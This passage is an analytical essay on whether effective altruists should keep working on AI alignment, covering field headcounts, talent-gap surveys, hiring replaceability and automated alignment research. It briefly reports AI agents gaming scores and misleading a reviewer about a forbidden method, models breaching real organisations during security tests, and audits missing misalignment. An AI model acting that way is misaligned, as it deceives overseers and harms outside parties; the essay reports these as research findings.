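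Government safety work has also grown. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, reports that by the end of the 2025–26 financial year the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure. The institute also funds research elsewhere, and in February 2026 its Alignment Project announced a first group of 60 projects. But some of the institute's growth comes at the expense of other safety teams, and people who move between safety jobs don't increase the number working in the field. The institute lists leaders who previously ran teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

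University groups are mostly small. The largest in McAleese's table is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people, and many of the others consist of one professor and a few students. Training programmes don't employ many people either. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has 20 full-time-equivalent staff in the table, but its graduates take jobs elsewhere. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill cites MATS as a reason alignment has a much stronger supply of recruits than the problems he wants the movement to take up.

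He also points to pay. He writes that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year, including equity, at some employers. He gives no source, and the documented figures are much lower:

- In the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert for a job with an August 2026 deadline, the institute gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top of that range, its pension contribution adds about £21,600.
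- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report paying experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to take part in a study at Anthropic. Over a 2,000-hour year, that would come to $300,000.

Both figures are consistent with MacAskill's claim because they exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary at a company whose value is rising fast. His number may well be right for the best offers from a few developers, but it is not typical of what alignment researchers earn. The UK government employs more than 100 technical staff for far less.

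His argument that ordinary incentives will keep alignment staffed is strong for jobs at AI developers, which account for between 15% and 42% of the technical field. It is weaker for jobs in government and at nonprofits, which often depend on donors and can't offer equity in an AI company. If an effective altruist leaves one of those jobs, money alone is less likely to bring in a replacement.

Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks that both companies and philanthropists put much more money into technical research than into policy. In his report's summary, he quickly estimates that the work of getting safety ideas adopted, such as drafting laws and briefing officials, receives less than 10% as much funding as research. He admits that he did not seriously try to measure the totals.

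### How far the value of one more person has fallen

If the problem's weight and the person's productivity stay the same in the earlier formula, w × a / L, only the growth in the field's labour, L, matters. This table gives the value of one more person in 2025 as a percentage of the value in 2022, using McAleese's headcounts and the three rates of diminishing returns discussed earlier:

| | Logarithmic (η = 1) | Square root (η = 0.5) | GiveWell model (η = 0.375) |
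|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, 300 to 600 | 50% | 71% | 77% |
| Non-technical, 100 to 500 | 20% | 45% | 55% |
| Both, 400 to 1,100 | 36% | 60% | 68% |

So the value of one more technical researcher has fallen by between a quarter and a half. If the number of technical staff keeps growing by 21% a year, the logarithmic curve implies that this value will fall by about another 17% each year, halving in a little under four years.

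An undercount doesn't change these percentages if McAleese missed the same share of the field in 2022 and 2025, because the field still doubled. The percentages do change if his coverage improved. Suppose 450 people worked on technical safety in 2022 and he found only 300 of them, but he found everyone in 2025. On the logarithmic curve, the value of one more person would then have fallen by a quarter instead of a half.

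But an undercount can change whether a member should choose alignment or another problem. In the invented example, one more member of the movement added 0.02 in alignment and 0.04 in AI welfare. With McAleese's count of 600 alignment workers instead of 1,500, the member adds 10 × 3 / 600 = 0.05 in alignment and should stay. Adding Olson's company figures and the AI Security Institute's newer headcount brings the total to about 940, which lowers the figure to 0.032, so the member should move to AI welfare. The two options tie at 750 workers. The best available counts fall on both sides of 750, mainly because there is no agreed definition of a safety researcher at OpenAI.

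Headcounts can also exaggerate crowding, because L is supposed to measure labour in units of ordinary workers, and a field that doubles in three years must be full of beginners. If each newcomer does half as much as someone who was there in 2022, going from 300 people to 600 increases labour by only 50%, and adding an experienced researcher is still worth two-thirds of what it was before.

### Whether alignment has become more important

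On the logarithmic curve, one more researcher is worth as much now as in 2022 only if w has doubled. The events of 2026 are a reason to think w has risen. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. But it still finds the most worrying behaviours hard to identify reliably before a release.

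The developers also acted as if the problem had become more serious. Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

How much this should raise w depends on what someone believed beforehand. Suppose someone used to put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and now puts it at 20%. If each additional researcher removes the same share of the risk as before, w has doubled and cancels out the doubling of the workforce. But someone who already put the chance at 60% can't double it. So the people who were most worried about alignment in 2022 are least able to argue that growing danger has made up for crowding, although their w was already high.

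The incidents also give mixed evidence about how far extra effort would go. Audits that miss severe misalignment might mean that the problem is harder than people thought, which lowers w, or that a lot of useful auditing work remains to be done, which raises it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the incidents, but it found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models. It suspects that better training environments are responsible. If it is right, alignment work is having some effect.

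Incidents increase L too. A company that has to halt training until its safeguards improve loses money every week, so it has a strong reason to hire people who can improve them. Since researchers take years to develop experience, an incident probably raises the value of one more good researcher until the money it attracts has produced more of them. An altruist who already has the skills can take advantage of that period, but a student who starts studying because of the 2026 incidents may arrive after it has ended.

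### Parts of alignment that the growth has missed

McAleese's 600 researchers are spread very unevenly. He assigns each organisation to a category, and adding up the staff in some of them gives these totals:

| Category | What the work is | Technical FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 122 |
| Evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | 100 |
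| LLM safety | Making language models behave as intended | 82 |
| AI control | Preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned | 11 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 8 |
| Theoretical AI safety | Other formal work on alignment | 4 |

These totals are rough because each organisation gets only one label. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, and another 190 people fall into a miscellaneous category. Some of them surely work on control or theory, but the difference between 122 and 8 is too large for mislabelling to explain easily.

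Agent foundations seems to have shrunk while the wider field doubled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which McAleese lists with 10 people in this area, closed its technical programme in 2024. Counting those 10, the organisations in this category that already existed in 2022 would have had about 17 people.

If returns are logarithmic, an extra person does more good in agent foundations than in interpretability when doubling agent foundations would be worth more than about a fifteenth as much as doubling interpretability. A researcher who believes this condition holds can move to a neglected problem without leaving alignment. MacAskill's argument from neglect therefore doesn't by itself favour AI welfare or space governance over the neglected parts of alignment.

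Companies have commercial reasons to fund some alignment work and not the rest. Customers complain when a chatbot flatters them or makes up a source, and a business won't let an AI agent read its email if a stranger's message can hijack the agent. Research on these failures improves the product, but a proof about how a superintelligence would revise its own goals won't improve next year's model. There are exceptions, such as Anthropic's interpretability research, which goes well beyond what its customers ask for. Still, the pattern gives donors and altruists a reason to look first at the questions with no commercial use.

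They should also ask why a subfield is small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also appears in McAleese's non-technical table, as an advocacy group that started in 2024. It closed its technical programme and took up advocacy, which suggests that some of the people who knew agent foundations best had come to think other work was more useful. Dickens accepts that parts of technical research may be short of money, but points out that several funders already look for neglected directions, including the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. A newcomer looking for work the field has overlooked is therefore competing with people who do this professionally.

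Growth can make people who find new research directions more valuable relative to other researchers. Suppose someone comes up with a direction that makes the whole field 0.5% more productive. That is worth as much as 1.5 extra researchers in a field of 300 people, and 3 in a field of 600. Each ordinary researcher adds half as much after the field doubles, so the absolute value of finding the direction stays the same. MacAskill gives AI control as an example of this kind of work, because its founders noticed something important that almost nobody was doing.

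This works only when an idea spreads as the field grows. Someone who makes ten colleagues 5% more productive adds half a researcher's worth of work, however large the field is, and that work loses value as the field grows, just as everyone else's does. Most people who choose research directions for a living lead teams of about ten. So growth favours someone who starts a line of research that hundreds of others take up, and very few people have done that.

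### What is left when AI systems do the research

Companies can now add labour to alignment without hiring anyone. MacAskill expects that once AI can do a job, an organisation will be able to buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without quality falling as it buys more. This has started to happen for some alignment research. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton 2026) described an AI agent that, with very little human help, reduces safety failures such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers when working on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. That result bears on superintelligence as well as on current products, since humans will be the weaker supervisors if models become smarter than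 they are.

In August, Chen and colleagues tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a wider range of problems. They chose ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others proposed ways of training a small open model to avoid it. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's findings and try again for up to 48 hours.

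The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, and that mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

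Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and six researchers closed 20%. This makes the agents' lead look larger because it compares their best method with the humans' average. Anthropic describes the agents' method as 20% better than the best human idea on deception.

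The humans also had one attempt each, while the agents' winning score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better. The comparison would be fairer if the humans could see their scores and try again.

But the agents are so much cheaper than people that they don't need to be better. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost about $128 to run for 6.4 hours, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. A company that can get 150 attempts at that price has little reason to pay a person to make them. When an effective altruist leaves this kind of work, a few more agents may replace them, with almost no loss to alignment.

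Another of the study's results counts against the view that human judgment about research directions will stay scarce. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so starting from an experienced researcher's suggestion had no measurable benefit on these problems.

The suggestions were about how to fix failures, though, and people had already decided which failures to fix and how to measure them. Those decisions mattered because the methods agents developed for only one test didn't carry over to others. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than MacAskill's critics made: judgment about methods may be losing its value where good tests exist, but judgment about what to test isn't yet.

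Chen and colleagues list the same limit among the problems they expect when AI systems align other AI systems. Agents have no test to work against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. They learn slowly when a failure appears only after days of work, since each attempt then takes days instead of half an hour. They may also cheat. The study's monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might succeed.

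This kind of measurement failed in Anthropic's security incidents. The company's audits had missed the misalignment, and no number of agents working to improve an audit score would have found it. Someone who can notice such a failure and turn it into a reliable test becomes more useful as agents get cheaper, because each new test allows hundreds of attempts at a fix. It is uncertain how long people will keep that advantage. Chen and colleagues propose automating this step too, with a system that would build a realistic test from a few examples of a new failure.

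## What a talent gap does and does not show

A talent gap is a reported shortage of people able to fill a kind of role that organisations want filled. Alignment organisations still report one, even though the field has grown and AI agents now do some of its research. The gap doesn't by itself show that a particular altruist should go into alignment or stay there, though people often treat it as a reason to do so. The altruist may not have the scarce skill, may be hardly better than the next applicant, or may have something more valuable to do elsewhere.

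### Where the idea came from

In effective altruism's early years, most members heard the message that good projects lacked money. Many took up earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From 2014, large funders such as Open Philanthropy paid for work on AI and other favoured problems, and demand for certain kinds of staff rose faster than people could acquire the skills. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) spread the new message.

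Richard Ngo, in *The career and the community* (2019), calls the phrase "talent-constrained" very misleading. Because of it, talented people, many of them recent graduates with little work experience, looked for jobs in the movement, failed to find them and became disillusioned. Ngo had expected getting into AI safety to be easy. He couldn't remember reading that claim in any 80,000 Hours article, and thought he had picked it up from the students around him.

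Organisations' reports at the time seemed contradictory. According to *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, an October 2018 forum post, leaders said they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet between them they had hired only 30 to 50 people in a year, and they sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified. The post explains that small organisations can train and manage only so many newcomers at once. For example, a group of 20 that can grow by a quarter each year has five places. If 50 good people apply, it rejects 45, but it would still pay a lot to fill one of the five places with someone better.

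The same dispute recurred in February 2026, when Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why jobs on supposedly neglected problems attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many of those applicants don't quite fit the roles, and that a problem can need more people while its organisations lack the managers to absorb them. Nick answered that donors should then pay for managers and training, and that technology companies had hired and trained imperfect candidates during the pandemic surge in demand. If Barnes is right about management, Nick seems right about what donors should fund. These organisations lack absorptive capacity, the ability to put new people to good use in a given period, and another good applicant doesn't add to it unless that applicant can manage others.

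### What 80,000 Hours corrected

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours listed nine misconceptions about the term in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* and accepted part of the blame for them. The main correction is that problems usually lack people with particular skills rather than talented people in general. In AI, 80,000 Hours named machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood alignment, people able to run a nonprofit of under 50 staff, and policy experts with the background for influential government posts. More specific profiles are harder to hire for, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily contribute.

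A talent gap also doesn't make the job easy to get. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire as usual would still accept only 3–30%. An organisation may also value its existing staff highly without making hiring its top priority, because adding new staff requires a hiring round, which takes time and can go wrong.

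An employer may have a real shortage and still not raise pay, contrary to what an economist might expect, because a rise for one newcomer often means a rise for everyone. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, hiring that person costs 2.1 times the old salary: 1.1 for the newcomer and 0.1 for each of the other ten. Some of the people employers want also aren't very interested in money. 80,000 Hours still thinks employers should consider raising pay.

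80,000 Hours also gives a precise definition that it and other organisations sometimes use. An organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. This compares a person's work with their donations *at the same organisation*. A banker can use it to decide whether to join an alignment group or donate to it, but it was never meant to help an alignment researcher decide whether to move to AI welfare. Much of the confusion about talent gaps in choosing a cause comes from treating an answer about whether to work or donate as an answer about which cause to work on.

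### What the leaders were asked

Most of the survey figures come from the Leaders Forum, now called the Meta Coordination Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism has run annually since 2016. The EA Forum's entry on it describes an event for a few dozen core members of the movement, including founders and major donors. In the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, leaders had to state the value of their last junior and senior hires in donations.

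80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 people. They rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for being short of talent and 1.5 for being short of money. Asked what their organisations would need more of over the next five years, 20 chose operations staff and 20 chose managers, but only 11 chose technical expertise in AI, though 19 thought the movement as a whole would need it. The sample included one person each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so it is weak evidence of what alignment teams in particular were short of.

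The large sums depend on exactly what the leaders were asked to imagine. The table compares the 2018 question, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), with the questions in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which 25 people answered.

| Payment that would make up for… | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
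| losing a recent hire, who then works for nobody for three years (2018, medians) | several hundred thousand dollars | millions of dollars |
| leaving a role unfilled (2024, means) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| hiring the second choice instead of the first (2024, means) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

Only the last row accounts for the organisation's option to hire someone else. On these averages, an organisation that has to take its second choice loses about a third of the value of filling the post, for both junior staff (33%) and senior staff (31%). So anyone who treats the full value of filling the post as the successful applicant's contribution to the organisation overstates that contribution by a factor of about three.

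Even the third is uncertain. The leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions too hard. Their answers typically spanned two or three orders of magnitude, so a few very high ones can dominate a mean. The organisers had also chosen attendees for their role in decisions about the movement's branding and funding, so the attendees were not a sample of alignment employers.

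Measuring a person's work in dollars adds a further distortion. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of progress a year and another $100,000 buys the organisation 1 unit. The researcher is worth $1 million to it. If a rich donor then gives so much that the organisation runs out of good ways to spend, another $100,000 might buy only half a unit. The researcher is now worth $2 million without having achieved anything more. Alignment organisations with generous funders will therefore report large talent gaps partly because extra money is less useful to them, which gives an altruist no reason to think the work itself has become more valuable. 80,000 Hours lists easy fundraising among its possible explanations for the high figures.

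The 2024 respondents also thought people other than altruists could fill AI safety's gaps. Of the statements about AI safety put to them, they agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

### How much the best applicant adds

How replaceable a successful applicant is depends first on how good the runner-up is. Suppose the best applicant for an alignment job would do work worth 100. If the runner-up would do work worth 90, the best applicant adds 10 by taking the job. If the runner-up would do work worth 40, the best applicant adds 60.

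These figures leave out Todd's point that the unsuccessful applicant is now free for another job. Suppose the runner-up, whose work in the first job would have been worth 90, takes another alignment job that would otherwise have stayed empty and does work worth 70 there. The first person's decision then adds 10 + 70 = 80. If the first person could instead do work worth 50 in AI welfare, they should do that when taking the alignment job adds 10, and take the alignment job when it adds 60 or 80.

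A close runner-up reduces an altruist's impact most when the field has no other job for them. If many alignment posts are empty for want of suitable people, a strong runner-up will soon find another one. But when hundreds of good applicants are chasing a few posts, the runner-up may leave the field, and the altruist who got the job has added little. This could happen even where other employers are hiring. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of competitive hiring in which people who narrowly miss a job at a leading firm go back into the pool, where other employers can't tell them from weaker candidates. The model concerns ordinary industries, but small nonprofits that run separate hiring rounds may well have the same problem.

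The best applicant's usual lead over the second-best depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicant pools in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the top two shrank as more people applied and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than most, the gap grew. 80,000 Hours concluded that in jobs where ability is log-normally distributed, the top candidate becomes less replaceable as competition increases.

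The conclusion is true of the absolute gap but not of the proportion. The table below converts the average scores of the top two people in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 to log-normal ability, with the median applicant producing 100 units.

| Applicants | Best | Second-best | Gap | Second-best as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 466 | 272 | 194 | 58% |
| 100 | 1,228 | 857 | 371 | 70% |
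| 1,000 | 2,557 | 1,917 | 640 | 75% |

The gap more than triples because the winner of a larger contest is a better worker, even though the runner-up is proportionally closer. A larger contest does not make any particular applicant harder to replace. In a normal distribution, for example, someone two standard deviations above average has about an 80% chance of being the best of ten people but only a 10% chance of being the best of a hundred.

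80,000 Hours was unsure how output is distributed in real jobs. It had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but suspected that it varies more in research. It also tested what happens when employers misjudge ability, and found that the true gaps between candidates became smaller. This matters for the leader surveys because a leader who reports a large difference between their first and second choice rarely sees the second choice do the job.

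When an employer hires many people at once, the gap between the last person hired and the first person rejected is much smaller. Assuming that ability is log-normally distributed and there are ten posts to fill, 80,000 Hours found that the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the difference between the top two. An AI company building a large safety team is in roughly this position, so an altruist who would only just get in can probably leave the place to someone else with little loss, though an outstanding applicant can't assume the same.

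### Which roles are hard to fill now

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They reported plenty of promising junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. As a result, many organisations hire only people who can already work almost alone. They also rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

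Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, gathered what others had published over about three years, together with a few interviews of her own. Her findings differ a great deal by role:

| Role | Reported situation by spring 2026 | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical researchers | Very selective fellowships, with 2,000–2,500 people expected to finish in 2026 | Few programmes publish what their alumni do next |
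| Senior researchers and research managers | Scarce, which limits how many juniors a team can take | Much of it comes from MATS |
| Information security specialists | Nearly half of AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board ask for the skill | AI may soon change the work |
| Policy staff | Demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators | Almost no recent public data |
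| Senior operations staff | Among the hardest posts to fill | Partly unpublished interviews |
| Grantmakers | Only 30–60 worldwide, too few to follow up every promising opportunity | Comes mostly from grantmakers themselves |
| Leaders and founders | Probably scarce | Anecdotes |

Zurek had been involved in AI safety for only four months, and she warns that she relied on a few people and organisations that publish a lot. They know the field well, but some of them also run training programmes and so stand to benefit if people believe the field needs more trained people.

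The number of fellows is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of researchers. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 fellows sought to do so this year, they would need 1,600 jobs. McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025. That estimate was probably too low, and some people attend more than one programme. Even so, a large share of this year's fellows will probably not find paid work in the field unless it grows extraordinarily fast.

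Chris Clay argued in August 2025, in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for everything else. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. He thinks someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be exceptional at government or advocacy work but never try it, because research looks like the only way into the field. One commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed about management jobs, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people, but someone with a business degree can't easily learn enough about the technical work to set its priorities. Another reader suggested that organisations avoid untested operations staff because weak operations can damage the whole organisation, while weak research mostly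 wastes a mentor's time.

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, tried to enter by this other route. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (June 2026) describes her six months of volunteering, courses and events. Careers advisers told her the field needed her skills, but she rarely saw jobs for them on job boards. She did unpaid work for two AI safety organisations, redesigning one's events page and rebuilding the other's website. By June she had promising leads but no confirmed contract. A commenter blamed too many applicants and too little money.

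Her case is only one, but it shows how loosely people use the word "generalist". Marais uses it for a specialist in anything except research and policy, while the scarce generalists Zurek describes are mainly senior operations people and others who know the AI safety field well. Demand for Marais's own skill, web development, has also changed before. 80,000 Hours saw significant demand for web developers in 2016, but in the 2018 survey no leader chose web development as something the movement as a whole would need more of.

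A student choosing a field has to look further ahead than most employers do. MATS's interviewees expect demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take it over, and demand for people who can choose research directions to rise. Nobody has systematically checked how well MATS's previous report, from 2024, predicted hiring. A shortage of senior managers today gives a new graduate little reason to expect a job, though it may be a reason to spend some years learning to manage elsewhere.

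### What vacancies leave out

80,000 Hours once suggested that people use these surveys to find their comparative advantage, which may lie in a skill that the movement needs and that they are unusually good at compared with other members. This is reasonable advice for choosing between roles that employers already offer, but it helps much less in choosing between alignment and a problem with almost no employers, because only employers can report vacancies. If three organisations work on a problem and each has one opening, a survey will find three vacancies, even if the problem could usefully occupy 300 people.

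For example, in 2018 only two leaders said their organisations would need more philosophers, and none said the movement would. In 2024, philosophical training scored 3.0 out of 7 for its value to the movement, compared with 6.8 for leadership and strategy. The leaders were judging mostly by the needs of existing organisations and problems, so these results don't show that philosophers have little to offer. Research on which AI systems could have interests needs philosophers. 80,000 Hours attributed the 2018 result to the number of philosophers the movement already had, and if that is still true, moving some of them to AI welfare would do little harm to the movement's other work.

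A field may have no vacancies because it is unpromising, so a lack of vacancies isn't evidence of a hidden need. But the vacancies in alignment took years of work to create. Job adverts in 2010 would have shown almost no demand for alignment researchers, though a few people were then starting the work that later created that demand. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) traces the field's success to conceptual work before 2016, which established why the problem mattered and what people could do about it, followed by about five years in which people built up skills and careers. Acelas also asks whether the same approach would work for the other grand challenges of AGI.

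## Whether effective altruists are better suited to the neglected problems

Starting a field takes people who can work without vacancies, settled methods or much feedback, and MacAskill thinks effective altruists are unusually good at this. For the movement to have a comparative advantage, though, its lead over other workers has to be larger on the new problems than in alignment. Let M be what a typical member produces in a year, and O what the outsider who would otherwise do the work produces. The claim is then

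M(new) / O(new) > M(alignment) / O(alignment).

This is the opportunity-cost test from the England and Portugal example, with the terms rearranged. If members produce three times as much as outsiders in both AI welfare and alignment, they have a large absolute advantage in both and a comparative advantage in neither. Most of the arguments for the movement's suitability concern only the left-hand side.

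### The traits MacAskill wants

The traits MacAskill lists in his October 2025 post include a concern for truth, attention to the scale of problems, readiness to change one's mind and willingness to bear personal costs. When he discussed the post with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned a "scout mindset" (trying to see things as they are instead of defending a side) and scope sensitivity (caring more about a problem when more is at stake).

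He thinks people with this mentality have been good at "going into weird, poorly scoped areas" and working out what matters most there. In an established field, a researcher can learn the methods from a supervisor, and a failed test or a harsh reviewer will expose a bad idea. Someone studying how thousands of AI agents with the same character will behave over many years has few methods to copy, so they have to rely more on their own judgment.

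MacAskill also gives a reason to expect good judgment from altruists. People who earnestly want to do good have a motive to be accurate, because false beliefs make them worse at it, whereas a contrarian can win a following with ideas that are merely interesting. But this motive doesn't help people correct mistakes they never discover. An altruist who is wrong about whether an AI system suffers may never find out, so the motive helps least on some of the problems MacAskill most wants the movement to take up.

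Even if members do have these traits, their edge depends on how much each kind of work rewards them and on what else the work requires. These invented figures multiply the two effects:

| Work | Effect of the mindset | Effect of differences in expertise | Member's output relative to an outsider's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of AI welfare | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Drafting a space treaty | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Tuning current AI models | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
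| Aligning a superintelligence | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Here, the member has a comparative advantage in AI welfare over tuning current models, but not over aligning a superintelligence. The member has no comparative advantage in drafting treaties over either kind of alignment work, because the outsider is an experienced lawyer. So the movement could be well suited to some of MacAskill's problems and badly suited to others.

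### Koehler's comparison with other communities

In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argues that this work needs flexible people, since nobody yet knows which interventions will help and the answer may change quickly. It also needs people who reason in explicitly moral terms, because common sense offers little guidance on questions such as what rights AI systems should have. She argues that effective altruism provides both, and adds that a moral community can help its members resist the money, hype and power that surround AI.

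As evidence of flexibility, she points out that the movement's methods and goals are always open to renegotiation. As evidence of moral innovation, she lists ideas such as earning to give, concern for invertebrates, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. She then considers which other communities might do the same job:

| Community | Flexible | Explicitly moral | Morally innovative | Focused on AGI |
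|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | At least somewhat | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning | Yes | Less concerned with doing good | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety outside those two communities | Unclear | Unclear, leaning no | No | Yes, mainly misalignment and misuse |
| School of Moral Ambition, which encourages people to work on major social problems | Possibly | Yes | Not yet | No |

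Koehler directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours and was defending her team's practice of promoting effective altruism, so she had a stake in the answer. She also admits she doesn't know the other communities deeply.

Her comparison may well be the right one for choosing which movement to promote, but it leaves out many of the people who might otherwise do the work. Academic philosophers reason about morality for a living, and human rights lawyers and political scientists have spent decades on some of the questions about power that AGI raises. They could apply for the same research posts, even though they don't belong to a movement that 80,000 Hours could promote instead.

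Her argument also applies to alignment, because she includes both technical safety work and the newer problems in making AI go well. If she is right that people in AI safety seldom reconsider their assumptions, an effective altruist who joins them brings a habit that most colleagues lack. Where that habit is useful, it increases the movement's advantage in alignment, which weakens the case for moving to the newer problems.

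Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, disputes that the movement is flexible. Commenting on Koehler's memo, she called its AI safety wing "a talent program for Anthropic" whose agenda cannot be renegotiated. Ben West replied that effective altruists still do a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work. By his estimate, they usually make up less than 25% of trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but they made up more than 80% of the people on the scrappiest safety projects he had worked on. His estimate supports MacAskill's claim that members will make personal sacrifices, at least among the people West knows. Elmore's point, however, was that the companies attract the movement's best technical people regardless of what other work they could do. If so, many of them may not follow a recommendation to leave.

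### The best evidence comes from alignment

Comments on Koehler's memo also include some of the most direct claims about how well effective altruists perform. Eli Rose, who funds AI safety and movement-building at Open Philanthropy, thinks effective altruists in AI safety are "still person-for-person outperforming", for example in founding useful research agendas. Another commenter, calebp, goes further, claiming that the vast majority of people doing top-tier work in AI safety are roughly effective altruists. He names over a dozen well-known figures, most of whom work on technical safety.

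This testimony is about alignment, which many people in the movement have worked on for years. If Rose and calebp are right, M/O is high in alignment, so the movement has a comparative advantage in the new problems only if M/O is even higher there. People who replied to MacAskill's post also raised this difficulty, pointing out that those who do well on vague problems with little feedback are also the best alignment staff. MacAskill accepts this, but he can still argue for working on the new problems because they are neglected.

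The testimony may also overstate the edge in alignment. calebp acknowledged that he knows a lot of effective altruists, and the commenter David T pointed out that calebp's claim depends on which areas count as top-tier. If they are the small research institutes that the movement created and steers its members towards, most of their staff would naturally share its values. titotal objected that the people who build the models shape AGI more than anyone in safety does, and that many of them don't share those values.

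The definition of an effective altruist is also a problem. calebp includes people who wouldn't call themselves effective altruists, because they have values that are common in the movement and rare elsewhere, and MacAskill likewise cares about the mindset rather than the label. This makes sense for recruitment, but if people count as effective altruists because they do careful, ambitious, morally serious work, then effective altruists will by definition do good work in every field.

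One anonymous commenter in the memo suggests that effective altruists' advantage changes over time. The commenter writes that people once had to be weird to see that AI safety mattered, but no longer do. The commenter also expects that hard questions about what kind of future to build will soon require unusual people again. If that is right, the movement's advantage in a field is largest while the field still seems strange. AI welfare should then suit effective altruists better now than in five years, when MacAskill expects it to be a mainstream concern.

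### What members can do

Surveys of skills are easier to check than lists of character traits, though less flattering. In 2019, Rethink Charity asked effective altruists in which areas they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. The 1,206 respondents could choose several areas.

| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 27.2% |
| Management | 17.7% |
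| Maths and statistics | 16.7% |
| Operations | 10.9% |
| Government and policy | 9.8% |
| Machine learning | 8.5% |
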